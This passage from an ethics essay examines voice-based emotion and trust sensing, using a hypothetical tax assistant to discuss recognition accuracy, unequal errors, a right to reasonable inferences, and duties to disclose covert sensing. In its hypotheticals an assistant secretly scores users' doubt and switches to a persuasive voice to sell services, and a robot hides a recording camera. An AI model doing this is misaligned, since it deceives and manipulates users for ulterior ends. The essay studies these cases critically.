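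Barrett and colleagues' advice about wording is easier to apply to the voice. They say researchers should describe a scowl only as a scowl unless it passes all four tests. By the same rule, the tax assistant's log should record "reply slower than usual", which is a fact about the audio, not "trust: low".

### Current accuracy in natural conditions

The best recent comparison of emotion recognisers on natural speech comes from a contest that attracted 93 research teams. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. One task was to sort podcast clips into eight categories, such as anger, fear and neutral. The usual score is macro-F1, which combines the share of an emotion's examples that a system finds with the share of its labels for that emotion that are correct, then averages over the emotions.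 A perfect score is 100%.

The baseline system, which used only audio, scored 32.9%. *ABHINAYA* (2025) describes the system that came fourth. Its audio-only models scored 33.0% and 35.3%, while the full system, which combined several models and also used the words, scored 41.8%. The full system reached 44.0% in a test after the deadline, the best result at the time. Random guessing among eight equally common emotions would score about 12.5%. These systems are more accurate than random guessing, but they are wrong very often, and they do better when they also have the words.

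The scores also measure agreement with listeners. At least five people labelled each clip, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) says the majority vote was used as the correct answer. Nobody asked the podcast speakers what they felt. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), the test left out clips on which the listeners could not agree. A hesitant "Okay, good" might well have been left out for this reason.

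*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) lists the 17 labels that listeners could use for the podcast collection. Trust is not among them, and the nearest are "confused", "concerned" and "annoyed". The paper also cites a finding that about 81% of papers using IEMOCAP, another standard collection, reported results that others could not reproduce, mainly because researchers had no agreed way of dividing the data into training and test sets. Developers should therefore be wary of older, higher accuracy figures.

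Two studies from 2026 compared speech with what speakers reported feeling. In the larger one, *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) collected 12,285 short phone recordings in which 934 young adults in the United States described their situation, thoughts and feelings. The best models' predictions correlated with reported contentment at 0.37, with arousal (how activated people felt) at 0.35 and with sadness at 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Most of the predictive power came from the words. Predictions based on traditional measurements of pitch, loudness and rhythm correlated at only 0.15 for contentment and 0.11 for arousal, and for sadness they were nearly the same for everyone.

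The prompt invited people to talk about their feelings, which gave the words an advantage. The German study removed that advantage by having everyone read set sentences, and vocal measurements still did poorly. They correlated with arousal at 0.12 to 0.13 and with how pleasant people felt at 0.02 to 0.03. Reading aloud may have flattened people's expression, so natural conversation could contain more. Newer models that process audio directly did better in the American study, at 0.32 for both contentment and arousal, but the researchers think this is partly because such models also pick up what people say. Predictions in the American study generally improved as recordings grew to about 30 seconds of speech, whereas a voice assistant often gets only one or two seconds.

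### Unequal errors

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *CO-VADA* (2025) summarises research showing that speech recognisers make more errors with some accents and dialects, with children and older people, and with speakers who have disorders such as dysarthria, which makes speech slow or slurred. These transcription errors matter for trust sensing because a system that combines words and tone will start from the wrong words.

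Emotion recognition scores can also differ by gender. CO-VADA's summary mentions higher scores for female speakers, but which gender scores higher can depend on the emotion. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines how gender gaps change when models are applied to speech from a different collection. In one of its tests, a method scored 58.0 for men and 71.8 for women on anger, but 63.6 for men and 52.5 for women on sadness. A developer can't correct such a pattern by adjusting every score for women in the same direction.

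Trust estimates could be much less accurate for users with dysarthria. Suppose the detector responds to slow speech and long pauses, and so wrongly flags 48% of trusting users in this group, twice the rate in the earlier example. If it still catches 76% of distrustful users, only 15% of its flags in this group will be correct. The assistant will repeatedly explain itself, or slow down, for people who were satisfied with the answer. A voice baseline would help if their speech were steadily slow, but less if it varied from day to day with fatigue or medication.

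Better data would also help. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, draws on work by Project Euphonia, which collected a million utterances of disordered speech to improve word recognition. Nobody appears to have built a comparable collection for trust, and it would need evidence of what each speaker thought of the assistant.

Mohammad adds that a system that recognises some ways of expressing emotion and misses others implies to users which ones are normal, which can be especially unfair to neurodivergent people. Royer (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*, notes that people may gradually change how they express emotion to suit such systems. If a user learned that a brisk, bright "okay" stops the extra explanations, the assistant would soon be able to infer even less from their voice.

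### Unwanted guesses about health and identity

In the German study, the researchers deleted the recordings and kept only measurements of the voices. These measurements revealed little about speakers' feelings but predicted whether a speaker was male or female with about 92% accuracy. The researchers warn that nobody fully understands which other personal characteristics such data might reveal, and that future models may reveal more. Accent can also prompt guesses about ethnicity or national origin, and slurred or laboured speech about illness.

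An accurate trust detector could require a company to infer several things more sensitive than trust. To rule out fatigue or a cold as the cause of a slow reply, the system needs some way to detect both. It also needs a baseline of the user's voice, and a history of someone's voice may reveal a decline in health.

Users can't easily guard against this by watching what they disclose. Solow-Niederman, in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, points out that a model can learn a pattern from many people's data and apply it to someone who was never in the dataset. A company could use volunteers' voices to learn what illness sounds like, then apply the result to customers of its tax service, who had no reason to think that asking about a deduction would reveal anything about their health.

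### A standard for reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a standard for when an organisation may draw inferences about people from their data. They would add it to European data protection law, which in their view gives people some control over the data used in an analysis but little over the conclusions. Before drawing "high-risk inferences" at scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose. It would also have to show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable, although the organisation would not have to change it.

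Wachter and Mittelstadt propose treating an inference as high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or if it is hard to verify and the organisation uses it for an important decision. They leave open whether the law should require both conditions. The tax assistant's trust estimate is hard to verify, but deciding whether to explain an answer is not an important decision in their sense, because it has no legal or similarly significant effects. The company would therefore probably escape the standard if the law required both conditions. If either were enough, it would have to comply as long as sensing a user's private doubts counts as an invasion of privacy.

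Relevance is the easiest of the three justifications for the tax company to give. A user's doubt about an answer is directly relevant to whether the assistant should explain it, though not to what the company should charge them. Acceptability is less clear, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want the harm to privacy to be proportionate to the benefit and don't want the company to judge this alone. They also reject the argument that a practice is acceptable because users have come to expect it. The company could not show reliability today, because it would need a test on its own users, with short replies, ordinary microphones and separate error rates for different groups, and no published trust detector has passed such a test.

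Some philosophers would object that the standard restricts something people are entitled to do. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers that they have. Smith would prefer that Tom didn't know, but Tom has only drawn a conclusion from what Smith chose to tell him, and Mainz thinks it implausible that a thought could violate someone's rights. On this view, the same would hold for a conclusion that a computer draws from legitimately collected data.

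The argument is strong against the idea that inference is wrong in itself, but it supports the tax company less than it first appears to. Smith meant to tell Tom about the dialysis, while the tax user meant to say "okay" and may not have meant to communicate the pause. Mainz takes no position on how someone gives up a right over information, so the argument doesn't settle whether the company obtained the tone of voice legitimately. Mainz also accepts that Tom might have obtained the information illegitimately if he had asked for it knowing what it would reveal, and knowing that Smith neither realised this nor would have wanted it. A company that encouraged customers to speak so that it could analyse their tone would be in a similar position. Mainz discusses only privacy and assumes that the inference is correct, but a false trust estimate may still be unfair to the user.

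There are also practical objections. Ohm (2021), in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, notes that inference can be harmful but can also be science, and that it is hard to prevent one while permitting the other. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly address this by applying their requirements only to deployment at scale, which leaves room for experiments. They also acknowledge that trade secrets and intellectual property law could stop people from finding out how an organisation reached its conclusion. Speech-native models may leave the user no stated inference to challenge. In that case, the company would have to justify the model's behaviour instead, by testing whether changes in tone alone alter its replies.

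Mohammad's position is a reason not to set an impossibly high standard for these inferences. Mohammad denies that machines can ever infer someone's true emotional state, but thinks they can sometimes infer a small part of it well enough to be useful, and that they need some of this ability to treat people respectfully. People also misread one another, and they manage by checking. On the present evidence, an assistant could reasonably infer from the tax user's reply that something may be unclear to them, but it should drop that inference if the user says "no, that's fine."

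### If the estimate were accurate

Better detectors would reduce most of these problems. If 10% of users were distrustful and a detector was right 99% of the time for every group, 92% of its flags would be correct. Barrett and colleagues' criticism and the complaint about unequal errors would both be much weaker against such a detector.

Prégent (2026), in *Emotional Privacy*, argues that critics have concentrated on the faults of current emotion recognition and neglected what would follow if it worked as intended. A company can use a better test result to answer an objection about reliability, but not to answer a user who says that the system detected their doubts correctly and that those doubts were private. Accuracy could even strengthen that complaint, since a user loses less privacy to a system that is mostly guessing. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's standard, an inference must be acceptable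 as well as reliable, so a perfect trust detector could still fail.

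## Hidden sensing and the duty to disclose it

Covert sensing means inferring a user's state, or acting on that inference, without the user knowing. A user who doesn't know about an inference can't object to it. The tax user knows the assistant can hear them, but they may not know that it estimated their trust from their slow "Okay, good", or that it gave the next answer in a warmer voice because of that estimate.

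### What a company can hide

A company can hide the recording, the inference, how it uses the inference, or why. The company behind the tax assistant could hide any of these.

| Hidden | What the user knows | What the user doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The assistant answers when spoken to | The microphone stays on afterwards and picks up "that can't be right", muttered to a spouse |
| Inference | The microphone is on | Software scores how much they trust the assistant |
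| Use | Software scores their trust | A low score switches the assistant to a warmer voice |
| Purpose | A low score changes the voice, supposedly for their comfort | The company chose that voice because it persuades more people to pay for filing |

A company might disclose a purpose, such as "improving your experience", without disclosing that it scores users' trust from their voices. A privacy policy that mentions "processing voice data to personalise responses" would be accurate, but it would also be accurate for an assistant that only transcribes speech, so a user who read it would learn nothing about trust estimates.

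Recording is the easiest of the four to make visible. Meta's smart glasses have a light that comes on when the camera records, and the camera stops working if the wearer covers the light. Fortune (2026) reports an update that also shuts the camera off if someone has tampered with the light or destroyed it. The tax user would learn very little from a similar light on a smart speaker, because the microphone has to be on for the conversation anyway and software can analyse the user's tone hours later from a stored file.

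### Speech-native models with no trust estimate

Suppose the tax company replaces its trust detector with a speech-native model. The new model answers a doubtful "okay" more gently than a confident one, but it doesn't produce a trust estimate. The company can truthfully say that it doesn't calculate trust scores.

After engineers merge two pieces of software so that nobody can point to an inference about trust, the user's doubt still changes the reply without their knowledge. On a narrow reading, the company no longer senses trust. But if that reading ended the duty to disclose, companies could easily avoid the duty by merging their software.

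It makes more sense to base disclosure on how the model behaves. The company could record the same words in a doubtful voice and a confident one, run both through the model, and ask people who haven't heard the recordings to guess which reply followed the doubtful voice. If they guessed right for about 100 of 200 pairs, tone would have no effect that they could detect. If they guessed right for 140, the model would clearly be treating doubtful-sounding speakers differently. This wouldn't prove that the model detects trust, since it might be responding to slowness or low volume, but the company would still have to disclose that how users sound can affect the answers they get.

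Slight doubt in a user's voice might not affect some current models, since the models that Luo and colleagues tested rarely recognised faint frustration. An update could change that without the tax company intending it, so the company would need to repeat the test for each new model. Until it has run the test, it can't honestly tell users that their tone makes no difference.

### What companies have said about tone

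Google and OpenAI describe their models' sensitivity to tone in documents for developers, who decide what to tell the people who use their products. Hume AI, which sells a voice interface designed to respond to emotion, has a similar arrangement. According to Contrary Research's company profile, *Hume AI*, the interface returns transcripts with measures of vocal expression, and the company's ethical principles include transparency and consent. A developer could show those measures to the speaker or hide them.

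Amazon's Alexa is a less certain case. Mona Naomi Lintvedt, a legal researcher quoted in the University of Oslo's *Is it acceptable for AI to read your emotions?*, says that Alexa infers emotions from the user's tone. Her description comes from outside Amazon, so it doesn't establish what the company tells its customers.

Amazon was much more open with Halo, a wearable it launched in 2020. Halo's Tone feature analyzed the pitch and pace of the wearer's voice and told them how they came across during the day. According to The Hacker News (2026), the feature processed voice samples on the wearer's phone and then deleted them. Customers knew about the inference because it was what they had bought, and this openness allowed people to object. Senator Amy Klobuchar called Halo's collection of voice and body data unusually intrusive. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your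 voice all day* (2026) reports that Amazon removed the microphone from the next model after a public backlash. Amazon ended the line in 2023 but did not give privacy as the reason.

A patent application from Meta, made public on July 2, 2026, goes further than Halo. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* was among the early reports. The application describes a device, such as a phone or smart glasses, that records and transcribes a person's speech during the day. A model then infers their emotional state from the words and from sounds such as sighs and laughter. The system links each inference to the time, place and activity, and can also relate moods to when the person takes medication. An example of its feedback is: "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends."

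Meta's filing is a published patent application, not a product or a granted patent, although some coverage, including The Next Web's, called the patent granted. Meta told 404 Media that its patents often describe concepts that "may or may not be implemented", and eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) reports that the company might not build the device even if it gets the patent.

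The design still helps distinguish three things a company can hide: its inferences, how it uses them and its purpose. The wearer would see the inferences and the words behind each one. They would probably notice at least one use, since the application describes a fitness coach that eases off when the wearer seems tired. Critics distrust the purpose. eWeek reports that Josh Golin of Fairplay, an advocacy group, called the technology part of a broader effort by Meta to profit from advertising aimed at people's emotional vulnerabilities. The application doesn't prove that Meta has such a plan, but a daily summary of someone's sighs wouldn't show them whether advertisers benefited from it.

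### Danaher on robots that conceal what they can do

Ethicists have examined concealed sensing most closely in social robots, which are built to interact with people. In a well-known example from Kaminski and colleagues, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) asks what makes this wrong.

On Danaher's definition, a robot deceives when three conditions hold. It uses a signal, such as a statement or a gesture. The signal violates the expectations people normally have of it, usually by being misleading. And this serves some ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party such as its maker. Danaher then sorts deception by what the signal is about:

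- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. The tax assistant might say that a deduction expires tonight when it doesn't.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. The assistant might say it has been worrying about the user's tax bill.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have, as the averted eyes do.

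Danaher doesn't think simulated feeling is usually deceptive. He bases this on ethical behaviourism, a view about evidence that takes no position on what robots really feel. Nobody can observe another person's inner states, so people judge whether a friend cares about them by how the friend behaves. If a robot behaves just as consistently and completely, Danaher argues, people have equally good grounds to treat its concern as genuine. Sherry Turkle, one of the critics Danaher answers, holds that simulated feeling is never feeling.

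Danaher considers hidden state deception much more serious, and in some cases a betrayal. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thick relations, such as friendship, from thin ones, such as a sale. Friends have a shared history and owe each other loyalty, while a buyer and seller owe each other little beyond the contract and basic morality. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, and it typically involves a third party. Selling a robot as a companion encourages people to treat it as a friend. If it secretly gathers information for a company, its owner has reason to reconsider every past conversation with it.

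A tax assistant is hardly a friend, but Danaher points to fiduciary relationships, such as that between lawyer and client, in which a professional owes loyalty without friendship. Danaher also notes that such duties currently cover only a narrow range of relationships. But if a tax assistant had similar duties, it would breach them by using a customer's hesitation to make a sale.

#### Silence and misleading signals

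Danaher's definition covers covert sensing only when there is a misleading signal. Suppose the tax assistant displays a live transcript headed "What I heard". The heading suggests that the assistant took in only the words, so if the company is also scoring tone to sell more filings, this is hidden state deception. The same is true if the assistant replies "I only process your words" when a user asks whether it can tell how they feel.

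It is less clear whether an assistant deceives users when it says nothing about tone. Silence misleads them only if they expect a voice assistant to ignore how they sound. Some may expect this because they have used assistants that worked from transcripts, while others may assume that anything with a microphone can pick up tone. A company could therefore sense trust covertly without deceiving anyone in Danaher's sense, so a duty to disclose needs a further basis.

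The purpose matters too. If the assistant responds to a user's doubt by explaining the rule, it is helping with what the user asked about, and an ulterior motive is hard to find. Danaher suggests always asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve, a question named after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters to Roxane under another man's name.

#### Sætra's reply

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) rejects the distinction between superficial and hidden state deception, arguing that displaying a characteristic one lacks also conceals those one has. For example, a robot that pretends to ponder a question hides its ability to answer at once. On this view, both kinds are deception and can be betrayal.

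Some of Sætra's examples are weaker, such as the robot that fakes empathy. It conceals only a lack of empathy, while Danaher's category is about capacities that are present. But the objection fits trust sensing well. When a low trust estimate triggers a warmer voice, the warmth suggests spontaneous concern and also hides the score that produced it. Danaher's categories would treat the false suggestion as usually harmless and the hiding as serious, although both are part of the same act.

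The two also disagree about how to identify deception. Danaher's definition depends on the signal and the end it serves, while Sætra starts from the effect on the person deceived and doesn't require an intention to mislead. If a speech-native model learned in training to soften its voice for doubtful users, and nobody planned it, Danaher would need to find an ulterior end before calling it deception. Sætra could ask what users had come to believe, and would hold the people who built and deployed the system responsible.

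Sætra also describes partial deception, in which someone knows that they are dealing with a machine but can't help responding as if it were alive. If this is right, telling users that they are talking to an AI won't stop a warm voice from influencing them. Sætra's larger worry is that people whom robots repeatedly deceive will come to trust one another less, a hypothesis that Sætra says needs more research.

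Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between kinds of robot deception. Andres Rosero and colleagues tested Danaher's three kinds in scenarios set in medicine, cleaning and retail. The full title of AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) adds that this "depends on the lie".

### Bryant and Howard's four approaches

Robot designers also have to decide what a robot may sense. *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions* (Bryant and Howard, 2024) sets out four approaches for robots that read faces, and each has an equivalent for voices.

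| Approach | For a robot that reads faces | For the tax assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical non-use | Doesn't read expressions | Passes only the transcript to the model |
| Visible cue perception | Registers a smile but doesn't infer happiness | Logs "reply slower than usual" |
| Necessary informed consent | Reads expressions only with explicit permission | Analyses tone after the user switches this on |
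| Contextual appropriateness | Follows preset ethical guidelines without asking each time | Analyses tone while explaining a rule but never while selling a service |

Bryant and Howard rate each approach as low, medium or high risk for invasion of privacy, algorithmic bias, misuse of data and mismanaged consent. Non-use is rated low on all four, but it gives up whatever benefits the technology has. Informed consent is rated low on everything except bias, which permission does not correct. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they assume that the consent process works. Bryant and Howard acknowledge that this is difficult when permission has to be managed continually as situations change.

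Visible cue perception fits the advice from Barrett and colleagues to describe a scowl only as a scowl. Bryant and Howard rate its privacy risk as low because people display their expressions publicly. That reasoning applies poorly to someone discussing their income with a tax assistant at home. Logging only the length of a pause also does little to limit the company if the dialogue manager treats every long pause as a sign of distrust, because the rule that selects the response still makes the inference that was kept out of the log.

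Relying on contextual appropriateness spares users from answering the same question repeatedly, but it leaves the decision to whoever writes the guidelines. Bryant and Howard call this approach aspirational and doubt that it can extend beyond controlled settings.

Every approach that permits sensing requires the company to disclose it. Even with visible cues, Bryant and Howard want users to know when the robot is observing them, what it can and can't do, and how it uses and stores the data. A company can omit the notice only if it doesn't use sensing. Bryant and Howard consider this option easy to implement, but it may not be for a speech-native model, which has no separate detector to disable. The tax company might have to transcribe the speech first and give up the benefits of direct audio.

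### From one robot to millions of users

People in a room with a robot can see where it is facing and whether it has a camera, although a dishonest designer can exploit those cues. An assistant on a phone line has no visible body, so it is less likely to mislead people through its appearance, but they also can't see what it is sensing. Any disclosure has to come through words, sounds or a screen.

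A tax assistant's lack of a body also removes some of the risk. Torras argues in *Ethics of Social Robotics* that robots can influence people more than phones or watches can, because they can follow a person around and have a compelling physical presence.

Scale puts users at a disadvantage. If the assistant has five million users and the warmer voice leads one in a thousand to claim a deduction they would otherwise have checked, 5,000 people are affected, and none of them could tell from their own conversations that the voice had influenced them. The company could see the pattern by comparing users with and without the warmer voice, and it could change the voice for everyone overnight. But it can also spread the cost of writing and testing a clear notice across all five million users.

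### The argument for disclosure

Since silent sensing may not count as deception, the case for disclosure has to rest on what users need to know. It can be put in five steps:

1. The assistant infers users' trust from their voices, or changes its replies according to how they sound.
2. Users can't reliably discover this from the conversation.
3. Some users would act differently if they knew. They might type their questions, discount a reassuring tone or choose another service.
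4. The company knows about the sensing, or could find out by testing, and can tell users at little cost.
5. Anyone who responds to another person's private state in a way that may affect that person's decisions should tell them, if they couldn't otherwise find out and telling them is cheap, unless there is a strong reason not to.

The company should therefore disclose the sensing unless it has such a reason. The notice should cover what the company infers, how it uses the inference and why, because each could change what a user does. Someone might accept tone analysis that triggers an explanation but refuse the same analysis if it triggers a sales pitch. Disclosure may not be enough, because consent has its own conditions and the law imposes separate duties to notify.

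An inaccurate trust detector still changes how the assistant treats people, and a user it wrongly flags has even more reason to want to know, so the detectors' poor accuracy is not a good reason to reject the first step. The fifth step is easier to dispute, since it is a moral principle and people don't always follow it. For example, a shop that plays slow music to keep customers browsing seldom puts up a sign to tell them. The principle has more force for the tax assistant, because the assistant responds to an individual's doubts about advice that could lead to a penalty.

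### Objections to disclosure

#### Users will change how they speak

A user who knows that a hesitant voice triggers a long explanation may learn to sound brisk. The assistant's estimates of trust would then become less accurate, and it would be less helpful to people with real doubts. Some users might also feel watched and find the conversation tiring.

These costs are real, but the objection also supports the third step of the argument. If people would speak differently once they knew about the sensing, then knowing about it matters to them. A user who deliberately sounds confident has chosen to keep their doubts private, and hidden sensing works by taking that choice away.

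To measure the effect, the company could recruit volunteers for a study of voice assistants, tell half of them beforehand that the assistant analyses tone, and tell the rest immediately afterwards. It would then compare the voices in each group with the speakers' own ratings of trust. If a detector had been tested only on people who didn't know about it, the company would need to run this check before relying on it with people who did.

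#### Disclosure may lower trust

There is evidence that disclosure can reduce cooperation and trust. Sætra cites research on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated more with machines that didn't disclose what they were than with machines that did. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI for their work than in those who didn't. Trust was lower still when a third party revealed the use of AI.

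Both findings concern disclosing that AI is involved, which the tax user already knows. Learning that the assistant also analyses their tone could have a larger or smaller effect. Bryant and Howard suggest that transparency could increase trust by giving users a sense of control, but this is an expectation, not an experimental result.

Lower trust isn't always bad. If users trust the company less because they have learned something relevant about it, their earlier trust depended on not knowing it. But a user might also start to doubt correct tax answers simply because they dislike voice analysis. This under-reliance could lead them to miss a deduction. The company could reduce this risk by letting users turn off tone analysis and still get answers.

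Staying silent is also risky if users lose more trust when someone else exposes the sensing than when the company discloses it. An outside researcher could run the matched-voice test on a public assistant without the company's help, and a company with millions of users should expect someone to try.

#### People don't announce that they notice tone

Clients already expect a human accountant to notice when they hesitate, so the accountant doesn't need to say so. But most would expect to be told if the accountant ran the call through voice-analysis software. This difference in expectations is a reason to require disclosure from software even though we don't require it from human listeners.

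If nearly everyone came to assume that assistants respond to tone, they would learn less from a general warning, but they still wouldn't know what a particular company did with its estimates or why. Human listeners also differ from software in what they remember and how many people they listen to, so shared expectations about accountants are a poor guide to what people would accept from an assistant.

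The comparison with an accountant suggests a good way to disclose, though. A considerate accountant would ask, "Does that sound right to you?" and the client would understand why. Torras reports a similar proposal from the roboticist Van der Loos, that developers should pair each new layer of complexity in a robot's behaviour with a way of communicating the intention behind it. The tax assistant could say, "You sounded unsure. Shall I go through the rule?" This tells the user what the assistant inferred and how it is using the inference when it matters, so the user can correct a mistake.

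With current detectors, the assistant would often be wrong about who distrusts it. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, about three in four of those it flagged didn't. Many of them would be puzzled or annoyed to hear that they sounded unsure. It would be safer for the assistant to say once, near the start of a conversation, "I sometimes go by how you sound, and you can turn that off." After that, it could ask whether the user wants an explanation.

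## Emotional privacy and consent

A user who has heard "I sometimes go by how you sound" knows about the sensing but hasn't agreed to it. The tax company could argue that it doesn't need agreement, because people reveal their tone to anyone they speak to, and a client could reasonably complain about an accountant who ignored an obvious hesitation. If the accountant wrongs nobody by noticing a slow "Okay, good", it is hard to see why software would wrong someone by doing the same.

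The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has similarly argued that because someone who watches the street from a window doesn't violate anyone's privacy, a surveillance camera pointed at the same street doesn't either, unless the two differ in some relevant way. Critics replied that a state has coercive power and can keep its recordings, but Ryberg denied that this made the camera a violation of privacy. Prégent asks what would follow if emotion recognition worked perfectly, expects its defenders to argue in the same way, and tries to identify the relevant difference that Ryberg thought was missing.

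### Leaking and concealing feelings

Prégent begins with how people manage what others can tell about their feelings, which they can never fully control. Affective leakage is emotional expression that a person didn't intend, such as a blush or a clenched jaw. People can suppress some of it, but this takes effort, and someone under strain is unlikely to suppress it all.

People can also choose which feelings to show. In selective disclosure, they deliberately let chosen people see a feeling. In direct concealment, they make it clear that they don't want to share, such as by keeping a neutral face. In indirect concealment, they show something they don't feel, such as sadness at a colleague's loss. The tax user could do any of these by voice, dragging out "okay" so that the assistant explains more, saying a flat "fine" to close the subject, or saying "great!" without believing the assistant's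 answer.

A user's pause is hard to judge because its length doesn't show whether the user meant it as a hint. An assistant that responds to a deliberate hint is listening to what the user wanted to convey, but if the pause slipped out, the assistant is using something the user never offered.

Prégent defines emotional privacy at two levels. A person has actual emotional privacy when they control a particular piece of information about their feelings, and standing emotional privacy when they can exercise such control. In one of Prégent's examples, Daniel whispers something sensitive to a friend in a café, and the friend repeats it too loudly. Daniel has lost control of that remark, but he can still lower his voice or change tables. If someone drugs his drink and he starts blurting out secrets, he has lost the ability to control what he reveals.

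People constantly lose emotional privacy in ordinary conversation, and Prégent sees nothing wrong with that. On this account, something violates the right to emotional privacy only when it defeats a person's ability to manage how their feelings come across. Even then, strong enough reasons can outweigh the right.

### Human and machine listeners

Prégent argues that an accountant interprets a client's expression as part of a conversation, and may misread it or reconsider when the client says something else, whereas a perfect emotion detector treats it as a symptom of an inner state and largely ignores what the speaker meant to convey. People have room for tact and bluffing because their listeners are fallible, and a detector that always worked would remove that room.

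Prégent thinks emotion recognition becomes a different practice once it is reliable and continuously available, even though each technical improvement on human listening may look small. Small improvements also turned the mobile phone into a pocket computer on which calls are a minor feature.

One of Prégent's scenarios shows the harm. Marie, a surgeon known for her composure, is going through a custody dispute that she wants to keep out of the hospital. When she arrives at work, a monitoring system displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues and temporarily stops her from signing orders. Her colleagues now see her calm as an act, so looking calmer won't help.

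The weak point in this argument is the threshold. Prégent assumes that a fully functional system is by definition something other than a better listener, which anyone who sides with Ryberg can deny. The tax assistant is also a harder case for Prégent than the hospital, where Marie has an audience. If only software detects the tax user's doubt, the user doesn't lose face with anyone. They might still want to hide their doubt from the company, especially when it is trying to sell them something.

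The idea of a defeated ability does suggest a useful test, though. In Prégent's account, people can refute an impression as well as conceal a feeling. A user who says "no, that's fine" still has some say in how they come across if the assistant drops its inference, but very little if it goes on treating them as distrustful.

This test applies to inaccurate detectors too. Marie's colleagues reacted to the words on the screen, so a faulty monitor could have done the same damage. An unreliable trust detector could stop a user from managing the impression they give if the people or software receiving its output let it override what the user says.

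### Control, access and context

Prégent argues that the main theories of privacy miss this harm. Some define privacy as control over information about oneself, and others as a limit on other people's access to it. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity instead asks whether information flows according to the norms of a particular setting, such as medicine or friendship. As Prégent formulates them, these theories give different verdicts on the accountant and the assistant:

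| Theory | What violates privacy | Accountant hears the doubt | Assistant scores the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A person involuntarily loses control of information about them | Violation, if the doubt slipped out | Violation, if the doubt slipped out |
| Unwanted access | Someone gets information against the person's wishes | Violation, if the client wanted to hide it | Violation, if the user wanted to hide it |
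| Restricted access | Someone gets information without authorisation | No violation | No violation, if the company has authorisation |
| Actual access | Another person learns the information | Violation | No violation until an employee sees the score |
| Contextual integrity | Information flows against a setting's norms and serves its aims less well | No violation | Depends on the use |
| Emotional privacy | Something defeats the ability to manage how feelings come across | No violation | Violation, if the score overrides what the user says |

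Accounts of privacy based on control or unwanted access are too broad, since they imply that every perceptive listener violates privacy. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's more refined control theory counts only losses of control that result from another person's actions, but listening closely is also an action. Under the restricted access account, an institution can avoid violating privacy by authorising itself. The actual access account has an odd implication for automated services: a company could score millions of users and act on every score without violating anyone's privacy, provided no employee looked.

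Contextual integrity handles the tax assistant more convincingly. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, subject and recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A client's hesitation normally reaches one accountant, in confidence, as a passing impression, whereas with the assistant it reaches a company and may become a stored score. Nissenbaum similarly argues that ten people each glimpsing the contents of someone's shopping cart once is not equivalent to one party recording and storing them. This argument also answers Ryberg better than a general claim that machines are different.

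Under contextual integrity, departing from existing norms initially counts against a new practice, but the practice can still be acceptable if it serves the aims of the setting at least as well as the old one did. In tax advice, using the trust score to decide when to explain a rule serves those aims, while using it to time a sales offer does not.

Prégent's main objection to Nissenbaum's theory is that it relies too heavily on whatever has become normal. Once a hospital writes emotion monitoring into its protocols, the practice fits the hospital's norms. The same could happen if every tax service scored users' tone of voice for five years. Prégent would keep Nissenbaum's method but require the moral assessment to protect people's ability to manage their emotional expression. Emotional privacy seems better suited to this role than to replacing the older theories, since it offers little guidance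 on how long a company may store a score or who may buy it.

### An early experiment with ethical contracts

Another approach is to ask what users would agree to. Cowie, in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, reports that Baumann and Döring proposed two duties, to respect other people's control over access to information about their emotions and not to exploit the vulnerabilities this information exposes. They concluded that emotion-sensing systems should take no action that users "do not or cannot endorse". This standard covers both inferring a user's emotions and acting on the inference.

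Reynolds and Picard (2004), in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, tested whether an explicit agreement makes emotion sensing more acceptable. They argued that designers make moral choices on users' behalf, such as which emotions to recognise, who sees the results and how to use them. An "ethical contract" would state these choices so that users could accept or reject them.

The researchers used an online questionnaire about imaginary music and news services that detected joy, anger, sadness or excitement. Of 125 responses, 64 were complete and free of errors. Each participant read four scenarios, one per emotion. Of the 64 participants, 31 were randomly chosen to also receive a contract with each scenario. The contract stated who could see the emotional data, what the service would use it for and how it detected the emotion.

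Participants rated their privacy from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"). The average was 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one, both below the midpoint of the scale. The contract made no statistically significant difference to participants' willingness to use the service or to their comfort, though comfort rose slightly (p = 0.08).

The contract also went beyond disclosure by promising anonymity and having participants imagine a month in which the service had worked exactly as promised. A customer reading the tax company's terms for the first time has no such reassurance. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having an agreement from the effect of better protection.

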